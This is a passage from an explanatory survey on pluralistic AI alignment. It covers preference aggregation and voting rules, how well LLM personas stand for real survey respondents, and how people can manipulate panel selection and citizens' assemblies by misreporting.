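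Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common because language models tend to generate many versions of the same answer. The number of versions can therefore affect whose view wins. They also note that many developers replace each split among annotators with the majority's choice before fitting the reward function. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote. In this example, the blunt answer beats both others, so the 40 people lose the influence they had under Borda.

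### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each group influence in proportion to its size. They group people by their favourite answer and propose that a training method should satisfy four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if an answer rises in people's rankings, its probability must not fall.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the method must favour it.
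- *Population-proportional alignment*: each group's favourite must appear with a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population. If α is 1, the match is exact.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a limit that rises with a group's true size must apply to the probability it can obtain for its favourite by misreporting.

Picking a random person and giving their favourite answer satisfies all four. But pooled comparisons don't reveal people's favourites, so Kim, Zhang and colleagues use an upper limit on the share of people who have each answer as their favourite. For each answer i, u_i is the smallest share of people who prefer it to any one rival. People whose favourite is i prefer it to every rival, so they can't make up more than u_i of the population. The method gives each answer a probability of u_i divided by the sum of all the u's.

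For the 100 people and three answers, the result is close to proportional:

| Answer | People whose favourite it is | Upper limit u | Probability under the method | Probability if the system maximises pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.45 | 41% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.55 | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.10 | 9% | 0% |

Here α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits, 1/1.10, or about 0.91. A developer can calculate this guarantee without knowing the true shares. But no method that uses only pooled comparisons of M answers can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, which is 0.1 for 20 answers. Near-duplicates cause problems here too. If the model also offers a paraphrase of the answer at 20, and people are evenly split between the two versions, each has a limit of 0.10. Their combined probability is then about 17%, even though still only ten people want such an answer.

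Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. The answer at 2 beats both rivals in head-to-head votes, but no method that always chooses such a winner can satisfy the proportionality axiom. Kim, Zhang and colleagues add a setting that moves the system gradually from proportional probabilities towards the majority's choice.

The first experiment tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The second tested it on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward function. The win rate is the chance that a person prefers the method's output to a random film in the first experiment, or to the untrained model's answer in the second.

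| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, standard method | α, proportional method | α, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (standard method: RLHF) | 59.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Favourite colours (DPO) | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Level of expertise (DPO) | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Writing style (DPO) | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The film test shows a clear gain for small groups but a considerable loss of popularity. The language model results are weaker evidence because the researchers simulated the colour preferences, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for expertise and style, and the gain on expertise was tiny.

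Even perfect proportionality may not help individual members of a minority much. A system that doesn't know who is asking gives the ten cautious people their preferred answer only 9% of the time, and it gives everyone else an answer they dislike just as often. Overall, users get their favourite answer about 42% of the time, compared with 45% if the system always answers at level 2. Proportionality makes more sense when people see many answers and the overall mix matters, as in public debate or creative work. For private advice, letting users choose from several models would serve the ten much better.

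### Jury composition and voting rules

Panels that vote openly avoid some of the problems of pooled training, but the voting rule can still determine which group wins. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of reward functions that rank an AI system's candidate answers and vote on them. Each juror's reward function weights the same few components differently, so adding a juror takes only a small number of comparisons.

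Freedman tested this with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who gave different weights to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Every jury had 30 members, and the mixed jury took equal numbers from each century. Each jury chose among ten answers to each of three questions, and Freedman repeated the draw 200 times. The table shows the answer that won most often on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men.

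| Jury | Plurality or instant runoff | Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth century | No, on religious grounds | No, on religious grounds |
| Twentieth century | Extend the vote in orderly steps | Extend the vote in orderly steps |
| Twenty-first century | Yes, without conditions | Yes, without conditions |
| Mixed | No, on religious grounds | Extend the vote in orderly steps |

The mixed jury chose the sixteenth-century answer in 55% of draws under plurality, which counts first choices, and in 67% under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Under Borda and Copeland, it chose the gradual answer in 66% of draws. The sixteenth-century jurors were only a third of the jury, but they probably did so well under the first two rules because they agreed with one another while the other two-thirds were divided. The average correlation between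 their rankings was 0.74, compared with 0.50 among twenty-first-century jurors and 0.08 among twentieth-century ones.

On all three questions, the mixed jury's usual winner differed from every answer that the twenty-first-century jury usually chose, even though that century had a third of the seats. The voting rule also mattered more for the mixed jury. Single-century juries had the same usual winner under all four rules in seven of nine combinations of jury and question, but the mixed jury did on only one of three questions. The jurors were invented and Freedman chose their weights by hand, so the frequencies aren't evidence about real voters. Freedman preferred instant runoff because exact or near copies of an answer don't split its support, which is an advantage with generated text. But in this test it favoured a cohesive bloc over a widely acceptable compromise.

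### Keeping or discarding disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how raters and data processing affect a model. The study recruited 1,095 participants in the US and Germany, who each rated five AI answers to prompts related to gender. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

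These differences carried over into training, though they became much smaller. Across seven models, training on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than training on men's, by about 3 percentage points. Answers were about 5 points more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and about 5 points more after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Presumably, ratings from people who already found the answers emotionally aware changed the models less. The groups were far from unanimous, so a model trained on one group's ratings doesn't represent everyone in that group.

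How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on each version, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with models without this training.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
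| The first rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. Requiring full agreement worked worst, probably in part because it discarded most of the data. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, since averaging worked much better than using the first rater, even though both left one rating per answer.

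Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives, and that disagreement contains useful information. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. GPT-4o-mini scored the models for toxicity, not for how well they served outvoted raters. Averaging also hides who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The sample under-represented conservatives, gender minorities and older adults, so some minorities had less influence even before the ratings were combined.

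### Whether every view should have a seat

This section has so far treated the loss of a minority view as a failure, but some people would welcome it if the view is cruel or held by almost nobody. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues worry that a set of reward functions could match the population well and still include one that endorses behaviour most people would strongly reject. If the system picks a reward function at random for each request, every user will sometimes receive answers based on that one. They are therefore interested in removing outliers, the reward functions that most often disagree with a random person about which of two answers is better.

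For the 100 people and the answers at 0, 2 and 20, a random person disagrees with the profile at 2 in 22% of cases, with the profile at 0 in 25%, and with the profile at 20 in 75%. An outlier filter would remove the profile at 20 first, although wanting cautious answers isn't abhorrent, so a developer who wants to exclude cruel views has to judge their content.

Unusual ratings can also be careless. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency between annotators' answers was biased, so it won't cancel out in a large sample. That strengthens the case for removing careless raters, but not for removing consistent dissenters.

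The strongest reason for keeping unpopular views is that the majority may be wrong. Freedman imagines that researchers had built AI in 1956 and given it the values of the time, which most people would now call repressive. A filter that removed outliers in 1956 would have removed many of the people whose views later prevailed. But most unpopular views never prevail, and keeping them can also be harmful. In Freedman's mixed jury, giving a third of the seats to sixteenth-century jurors was enough to defeat equal rights for women.

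Coyne's distinction between treating annotators as evidence and treating them as a legislature also applies here. A developer who treats them as evidence can leave out people whose ratings are useless, but dismissing members of a legislature for their opinions undermines the reason for obeying the rest.

The case for including a minority profile also depends on how the system uses it. On a panel that votes by majority, a profile held by 2% of the population can raise an objection but can't determine an answer alone, so including it carries little risk. In a system that samples profiles or lets users choose one, the same profile produces answers that can harm other people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", under which users can adapt a model as long as it respects certain community rules. Such rules restrict what the system may do for anyone,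 rather than whose values count. Someone still has to write them, and if the same majority does, a minority can lose the influence it gained by being on the panel.

A committee rule guarantees a seat to a view held by one person in 1,000 only if the committee has at least 1,000 seats. This threshold excludes harmless and hateful views of that size alike, without anyone having to judge them. If a developer thinks a small group must be heard, such as people with a rare disability that affects how they use the system, the developer has to reserve a seat for it openly.

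## How well a profile stands for actual people

A group with a seat on a panel can still be poorly represented if the profile in that seat resembles none of its members. Averages and profiles voiced by language models both carry this risk, because they can look accurate for a population while getting individuals badly wrong.

### Why nobody is average

Suppose a developer measures 100 independent traits and standardises each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The centroid scores 0 on every trait. A person's squared distance from it is the sum of 100 squared scores, each averaging 1, so the typical distance is about √100 = 10. The difference between two people on any one trait has a variance of 2, so they are typically about √200 ≈ 14 apart. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, simulated 100 random points and got averages of 10.10 and 14.05 for these two distances.

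*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) quotes a calculation for 100 normally distributed traits in which more than 99% of people are between 8 and 12 standard deviations from the centroid, and only about 0.2% are closer than 8. The centroid matches most people better than a randomly chosen person would, but it is still off by about one standard deviation per trait. It is also much less extreme than real people. A typical person is more than one standard deviation from the mean on about 32 of the 100 traits, while the centroid is at the mean on every trait.

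The average caution score of 34 matched none of the 12 people because they fell into two groups, one blunt and one cautious. When people are scored on enough traits, the average profile matches nobody, even if they don't fall into separate groups.

In a classic study from clothing design, *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) found that none of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel was approximately average on all ten body measurements he considered. A man counted as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that usually covers the middle 25–30% of men. Of the 4,063, 1,055 were average in height, and 302 of those were also average in chest circumference. Adding sleeve length left 143, and adding the other seven measurements one at a time reduced the count to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 0.

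Because body measurements are correlated, 28 men passed the first five tests, whereas only about six would have if the measurements had been independent. Correlation has the same effect on opinions. Vowels used 58 questions on politics and values that 6,811 people had answered in LISS, a Dutch survey panel. The typical distance from the average still grew roughly with the square root of the number of questions, though it was slightly shorter than for independent traits. Correlation doesn't change the average squared distance, which is the sum of the variances, but it makes the distances more unequal, so an average profile suits some people fairly well and others very badly.

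How well a centroid represents actual people depends on how many traits affect the answer. About 15% of people are within half a standard deviation of the mean on both of two independent traits, but only about one in 15,000 is that close on all ten of ten such traits. A centroid may therefore be good enough for a narrow question about tone but a poor guide to one that involves religion, family and politics at once.

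### When averaged judgments contradict each other

An average can also combine views that no one could consistently hold together. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if they think the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
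|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each employee is consistent, but the majority accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*, and prove that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it has to handle every combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal influence and treat every proposition the same way. The group can avoid contradiction only by overruling the majority on the conclusion or at least one of the premises.

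If a developer turns the bottom row into a value profile and has a language model give advice based on it, the advice won't follow from any employee's actual reasoning. If the profile lists only the three premises, the model will probably recommend giving up the pay rise, which all three employees reject. If it also lists the conclusion, the profile contradicts itself, and the advice may depend on the order or wording of its lines.

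The averages aren't contradictory, since two-thirds of a group can accept each of three premises without anyone accepting all three. The developer makes a mistake by rounding each share to a yes or a no and treating the results as one person's beliefs. Keeping the exact shares is safer, but a system that treats them as independent will still estimate that (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the group accepts all three premises, when the true figure is zero.

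### Choosing a real person instead of the average

A developer can avoid such inventions by giving the seat to an actual member of the cluster. This increases the squared error, but by a limited amount. Let c be the centroid of a cluster with m members, and let z be any other point. Then

Σ‖x − z‖² = Σ‖x − c‖² + m‖z − c‖²

where the sums run over the members x. The first term on the right is the centroid's error, and the second is the extra error from using z instead. If z is a randomly chosen member, ‖z − c‖² averages the centroid's error divided by m, so the extra error averages exactly the centroid's error. A random member therefore has twice the centroid's squared error on average, as Arthur and Vassilvitskii prove in *k-means++*. The best member can't do worse than the average one, so its error is at most twice the centroid's.

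The four cautious people, at 95 and 105, reach this limit. A profile at 100 has a total squared error of 100, while using any of the four as the profile gives 200. The limit is reached whenever all members are equally far from the centroid, which is nearly true of people with 100 independent traits. Among 1,000 such people, the best representative would have about 1.6 times the centroid's error. A medoid minimises total distance instead of squared distance, but the same limit of two applies because the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to c plus the distance from c to z.

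Using a real person as the profile instead of a centroid adds error, but it gives the developer a set of views that somebody actually holds together. Any of the three employees would reject the pay sacrifice, as the whole group does. Unlike a centroid, a real person can also give reasons, answer questions that the survey left out and defend an answer to the people it affects.

But a person may reach a representative conclusion for unrepresentative reasons. Employee 1 thinks the safety measure won't work, and both colleagues disagree. Real people also have strong views on many subjects that the rest of their cluster doesn't share, and a developer who chooses one of them as a representative includes all of those views. Someone can explain and defend their views only if they are still involved. If the medoid is a row in an old dataset and the developer can't contact the respondent, coherence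 is the only one of these advantages left.

### Personas built from survey answers

When the people behind the profiles aren't available, developers often have a language model answer as each of them, using a description called a *persona* that tells the model whom to imitate. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from real answers to the ten World Values Survey items behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places people on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The researchers turned each answer into a sentence about the person, had 12 language models answer 35 other survey questions as each persona, and averaged the results by country.

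The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual average answers as a share of each question's scale, averaged over the models. In the other three methods, the model was told to answer as a typical human, a typical person from the country, or someone with given demographic attributes.

| Country | Typical human | Country named | Demographics | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
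| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.097 |
| Japan | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| All ten countries | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.108 |

An error of 0.108 is about one point on a ten-point scale. Value personas did best in every country and helped most where the models' default answers were least accurate. The difference in error between Ghana and the UK fell from 0.086 with the typical-human prompt to 0.035 with value personas. A fairly small number of personas per country gave most of the improvement, which is encouraging for small panels. However, some of the test questions, such as those on the importance of religion and the acceptability of divorce, closely resemble the items used to build the personas. Abels and colleagues also warn that models may have learned this well-known framework better than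 others.

The simulated answers varied much less than people's did. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, T, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, but this also tends to pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore replace the probability p_k of each answer with one proportional to

p_k^(1/T) · e^(βr_k)

where r_k is the answer's number on the scale, and they choose β to keep the average where it was. Suppose a persona gives the answers 1 to 4 with probabilities of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%, for an average of 2.98. Setting T to 2 changes these to 6%, 19%, 56% and 19%, and the average drops to 2.88. With the β term as well, they become 4%, 16%, 57% and 23%, and the average returns to 2.98.

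Abels and colleagues tested this correction on each question using a temperature fitted to all the other questions, and the spread of answers came much closer to that of human answers. But the correction adds randomness to each question separately, so it can make a minority answer appear about as often as it should without producing a persona who has any reason to give it.

### Right totals, wrong people

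Accurate country averages don't show that individual personas behave like the people they came from, and Abels and colleagues don't claim that they do. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested this using LISS data. They built personas from respondents' backgrounds and their answers up to 2023, then compared the personas' answers with the same people's later answers. The personas improved the match with the overall distribution of answers but were of limited use for predicting individuals. The personas did best on questions where people mostly agreed and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. This is a serious weakness in a panel because a bad stand-in does the most harm to groups with unusual views.

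A persona can have high accuracy without capturing how individuals differ. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that its best personas, built from a long-running German household survey, correctly predicted 78.8% of held-out answers. But if 79% of people give the same answer to a question, a persona that always gives that answer will score 79% without using any personal data, and will be wrong about everyone who answers differently. The paper's comparison of hard and easy questions is more informative. Richer personal data raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on questions that were hard to predict without it, but by only 2.2 points on easy ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many models had a low average error only because they stayed close to the population's average or to their own defaults.

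Personas can also match the totals on every question but misrepresent how the answers are related. Suppose the four cautious people among the 12 are also the only ones who want long answers. If a simulated population keeps both totals at a third but makes the two preferences independent, 44% of the simulated people will want one without the other, though none of the 12 do.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for this kind of error. They had Phi-3 mini, a small language model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They used both persona prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned on Reddit posts for each group. Fine-tuning matched human answers to individual questions better than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. They then calculated how strongly each pair of questions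 was correlated across the groups' average answers, and scored how closely this pattern matched the human one, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Source of answers | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Fine-tuned models | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

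Neither method came close to the human pattern, and the one with the better totals was further from it. A larger model might do better, and correlations between ten group averages differ from links between one person's answers. But Jia and Sharma's personas, which did represent individuals, also failed to reproduce how people's answers are linked. Clustering and committee rules both depend on these links, because a group is a set of people who agree on several things. A developer who builds a panel from simulated people may therefore include groups that don't exist and leave out some real ones.

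### Invented detail and stereotypes

The personas discussed so far started from real people's answers, but developers also have language models make up personas, and the made-up parts can introduce a bias of their own. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with realistic combinations of age, sex, race and US state, then had six models add progressively more detail. They generated about a million personas and used them to simulated US elections. The personas with only the initial census details came closest to the real results. As the models added more detail, the simulated voters moved to the left, until the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the real results were presumably in the models' training data.

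A vivid profile may not represent people accurately. Abels and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model that wrote their descriptions guard against broader inferences, such as that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything. Descriptions without this precaution gave less accurate predictions.

Invented personas can also turn people into stereotypes. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with descriptions written by people. The models emphasized racial markers and overused culturally coded language. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) gives "immigrant", "sanfrancisco" and "kimchi" as examples of the markers in Asian personas. The tone was often flattering, which made the stereotyping harder to notice. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the result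 "algorithmic othering", because it makes minority identities highly visible but less authentic. On a panel, a seat meant for a minority could go to a profile focused on ethnicity, when the people it stands for may care more about privacy or accuracy. These three models are now old, and newer ones may write better personas.

Combining profiles from several models may not represent people much better, because errors that the models share don't cancel out. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined the race and gender of personas that four models generated for 41 occupations. Three of the four had similar demographic defaults. The models under-represented Black workers in most occupations and exaggerated existing patterns for Hispanic and Asian workers.

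*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) explains why such findings can coexist with reports of successful simulations. The successes mostly concern population averages and multiple-choice questions, while the failures show up in questions that divide identity groups, in differences between individuals and in free text, all of which a panel of value profiles needs to get right.

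### Checking a panel against the people it represents

Researchers often leave out information readers need to judge a set of personas. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. Only 35% discussed how representative the personas were, and 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". About half mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text, and a third reused existing persona datasets unchanged. Batzner and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that includes the personas' task, the population they represent and the source of the data. Reporting these details makes a set of personas easier to assess, but the developer still has to measure how well the profiles fit the population.

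The simplest measurement is the distance from each person to the nearest profile, reported separately for each group. For the 100 people with scores of 0, 2 and 20, the panel 0 and 2 gives an average distance of 1.8, which hides the 18-point gap for the ten cautious people. Distances are also hard to interpret without a baseline. With 100 independent traits, an average distance of 12 to the nearest profile is better than the 14 expected from one randomly chosen person, but worse than the 10 expected from a single centroid. The test should include groups that the developer didn't use to build the panel, since a panel can fit the attributes it was designed around and miss others.

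A panel can be close to people on the measured traits and still predict little else about them. To test this, the developer hides some of each person's answers and predicts them from the profile that represents that person. Always guessing the most common answer gives a baseline for the score, and predicting from the person's own remaining answers shows what is achievable. Sorensen and colleagues' figure of over 70% for text profiles comes from a similar scale. The developer should again break the results down by group, because the overall score can be good even when the predictions fail for every dissenter. For profiles voiced by a language model, the developer should also compare the correlations between answers with those in the human data, as Williams and colleagues did, using shuffled answers as the low end of the scale and a split human sample as the high end.

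Neither test shows whether people accept a profile as theirs. The citizens' assembly surveys showed that people give some attributes much more weight than others when judging who represents them, and a developer's distance formula may not reflect this. So the developer should also ask people directly, preferably those whose answers weren't used to build the panel. Each person should rate several profiles without knowing which one is supposed to be theirs, because people can approve of a profile just because it is vague. They should also rate the answers that the AI system gives on the profile's behalf, since those answers will affect them.

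A high overall rating, like the 84 out of 100 in the abortion-policy trial, would be possible even if every member of a 10% minority felt badly represented. The survey therefore needs enough people from each small group to report that group's ratings separately.

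## Manipulating the panel by misreporting

Every method of building a panel relies on what people report, and some people can gain by reporting something false. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report. Simple strategyproof rules exist for one seat and one attribute, but they are hard to extend to realistic panels.

### One seat

Suppose three people have caution scores of 0, 0 and 6, and one profile must represent them all. If the developer uses the mean, the profile is at 2. The third person can move it to 6, their true score, by reporting 18. If the developer uses the median, the profile stays at 0 whatever that person reports.

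*Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) explains why the median is strategyproof. Someone above the median can change it only by reporting a score below it, which moves the median further from their own score, and the reverse is true for someone below. The median also minimises the total distance to the population, so using it to prevent misreporting does not increase that distance. But it does not reflect how strongly a minority disagrees. For the 12 people, the median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the four cautious people each scored 1,000.

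With several attributes, a developer can take the median of each one separately. Under Euclidean distance, lying still doesn't help, but the result can be bad for everyone. Suppose three people each want one thing from an AI system (caution, humour or detail), so their profiles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every attribute is 0, so the chosen profile has none of the three and is at distance 1 from each person. The mean, with 1/3 on each attribute, is closer to everyone, at distance 0.82, but anyone can shift it by exaggerating.

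Aziz and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. When the panel has one seat, no deterministic rule can always choose a panel in the core, treat all people alike and be strategyproof. The seat threshold n/k is then the whole population, so a panel is in the core if no other profile is closer to everybody. Their proof uses three-dimensional space, so it doesn't contradict the median's success on a line, but most value profiles have more than three dimensions.

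The developer can avoid this problem by giving the seat to a person chosen at random. A false report then matters only if the liar is drawn, in which case it can only hurt the liar. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (Gruszecki and Anshelevich, 2026) cites a proof that the expected total distance under this lottery is less than twice the minimum.

### Several seats

For two seats on a line, giving one to the lowest score and one to the highest is strategyproof, but the total distance can be up to n − 2 times the minimum, where n is the number of people. *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances* (Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) cites a proof that, for three or more seats, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike can keep the total distance within any set multiple of the minimum, even one that depends on n.

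A false report can now change which people share a profile. When all 12 people answer honestly, k-means puts its three centres at 0.5, 95 and 105, so the cautious third holds two of the three seats and outvotes everyone else if seats count equally. Suppose one person at 0 claims to want more caution and reports 12. Grouping this person with the other seven blunt people would add 114 to the total squared distance, while grouping the four cautious people together adds only 100. The best centres therefore become about 0.6, 12 and 100. The person who lied gets their own cluster, and the blunt side gains a majority because two of the three profiles now favour a blunt answer over a heavily hedged one.

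Such a lie can help even someone who cares only about the nearest profile. Suppose five people score 0, 0, 6, 10 and 10, and there are two seats. K-means puts the centres at 0 and 8.7, so the person at 6 is 2.7 points from the nearest one. If that person reports 100, k-means puts one centre at 100 and the other at 5, the mean of the other four scores, which is only one point from the liar's true score. Any report above about 22 has the same effect. Fotakis and Patsilinakos describe similar lies under k-medians.

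Greedy Capture gives no seat to a single report far from the others, but a person can still gain from a smaller lie. Its third profile for the 12 people is at 100. If one of the people at 95 reports 85, the smallest ball containing all four cautious reports is centred on 95, so that person gets a profile that exactly matches their true position. Aziz and colleagues note that their own algorithm has the same weakness.

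Fotakis and Patsilinakos get better results by assuming the true clusters are far apart. They call a population γ-stable if the best clustering stays the same when any of the gaps between neighbouring people shrink by a factor of up to γ. On a line, if γ is at least 5, giving each cluster's seat to a random member is strategyproof, and the expected total distance is at most twice the minimum. The rule leaves every seat empty if the reported scores don't form well-separated clusters.

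They also argue that most lies will be small, because people know little about distant groups and organisers can check large lies against public information such as an address or occupation. That is reasonable for the location of a library, but there is no public record of how much caution someone wants from an AI system.

### Free riding under committee rules

When people approve candidates, a common trick is to hide support for a candidate who will win anyway. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example of this *free riding* under Proportional Approval Voting. For each voter, this rule counts 1 point for the first panel member they approve, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third, and picks the panel with the most points. In the example, three voters approve A, B and C, two approve A, B and D, and there are three seats.

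| Panel | Points if everyone is honest | Points if one supporter of D reports only D |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| A, B, D | 8.2 | 7.3 |

The false ballot makes the liar look unrepresented on the panel A, B, C, so the rule replaces C with D. The liar now approves of three members instead of two. But if all five voters lie this way, reporting only C or only D, the panel must include both C and D, which leaves room for only one of the two candidates everyone approves of.

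Peters proves that this weakness is unavoidable. No rule that always selects a single panel can meet all of these conditions if there are at least three seats and n is a multiple of k:

- *Proportionality*: if at least n/k voters approve only one candidate, and nobody else approves that candidate, the candidate gets a seat.
- *Weak efficiency*: a candidate whom nobody approves doesn't get a seat.
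- *Strategyproofness*: a voter can't gain an extra approved panel member, while keeping the others, by leaving approved candidates off the ballot.

The proportionality condition is weaker than justified representation, so the theorem also covers rules that always choose a panel in the core. Peters found the theorem by having a computer check every possible rule for a small election, then extended it to larger elections by hand. The 2018 proof had a gap, which Peters later closed by adding the efficiency condition.

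Picking the candidates with the most approvals is strategyproof, but it can leave a large minority without a representative. Aziz and colleagues extend this conflict between strategyproofness and representation to clustering by placing each voter at distance 1 from the candidates they approve and distance 2 from the rest. They show that even with two seats, no strategyproof rule for a fixed list of candidates can satisfy proportionally representative fairness.

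Allowing several seats to hold the same profile doesn't help. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, prove a similar impossibility for rules that treat all voters alike in elections where parties can win several seats. They suggest a weaker requirement, that voters who approve nobody on the panel have no reason to lie. Most common rules fail even this, but a rule that maximises the number of voters who approve at least one member satisfies it.

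*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes experiments in which Lackner and Skowron counted how often at least one voter could gain by lying. Rules similar to the one that picks the most approved candidates were less manipulable than proportional rules, and rules that favour small groups were the most manipulable.

Free riders also have to know which candidates are safe. A person who wrongly assumes that A will win may cause A to lose. An organiser can make free riding harder by keeping the running totals secret until voting closes.

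### Claiming a scarce attribute

Quotas create an incentive for a much simpler lie, in which volunteers misreport their attributes to get onto a panel. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*. In their main example, a climate assembly has ten seats, eight for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of a seat, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance.

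The advantage shrinks as more people lie, but it doesn't disappear until 16 of them do. Twenty people are then eligible for the two seats, but only four of them really are less concerned. Those four can expect 0.4 seats between them instead of two, even though the panel still meets its quotas on paper.

Survey weights create the same incentive. In the sample of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, each graduate had a weight of 0.625. A graduate who claims to have no degree gets a weight of about 2.4.

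LEXIMIN, the lottery that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, can be far more vulnerable. Suppose a panel of four must have two graduates and two older people. A tenth of the volunteers are older graduates, a tenth are younger non-graduates and the rest are younger graduates. A panel with a younger graduate would also need an older non-graduate to meet both quotas, and none has volunteered, so younger graduates have no chance of selection. If one of them claims to be an older non-graduate, every panel that includes the liar has room for one honest younger graduate. LEXIMIN then puts the liar on every panel, because only that gives the other younger graduates the largest possible chance.

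Flanigan and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that a liar's chance of selection can rise from zero to 100% however many people volunteer. In eight real pools of volunteers, LEXIMIN remained highly manipulable even after the researchers enlarged the pools by copying them. A liar could succeed without knowing the algorithm by claiming the most under-represented value of every attribute, such as the education level least common among volunteers.

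Rules that limit the largest chance of selection resist such lies better. If a rule minimizes the largest chance, the most a liar can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of volunteers, provided that common types of volunteer can together fill the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues prove that no rule of the kind they study can do better in general. But in each of the eight pools, this rule gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

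Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both extremes with a rule called Goldilocks. It minimises

(largest chance / average chance) + (average chance / smallest chance)

A lottery whose chances run from 5% to 40%, with an average of 10%, scores 4 + 2 = 6. On real data, Goldilocks's smallest chance was close to LEXIMIN's, while its largest chance was close to the lowest possible.

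A more recently proposed rule, MaxEntropy, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) prove in *Maximally Random Sortition* that it also resists false claims as well as possible under similar assumptions. The table shows the younger graduate's chance of being selected when claiming to be an older non-graduate, found by counting the valid panels.

| Volunteers | LEXIMIN | MaxEntropy |
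|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 80% |
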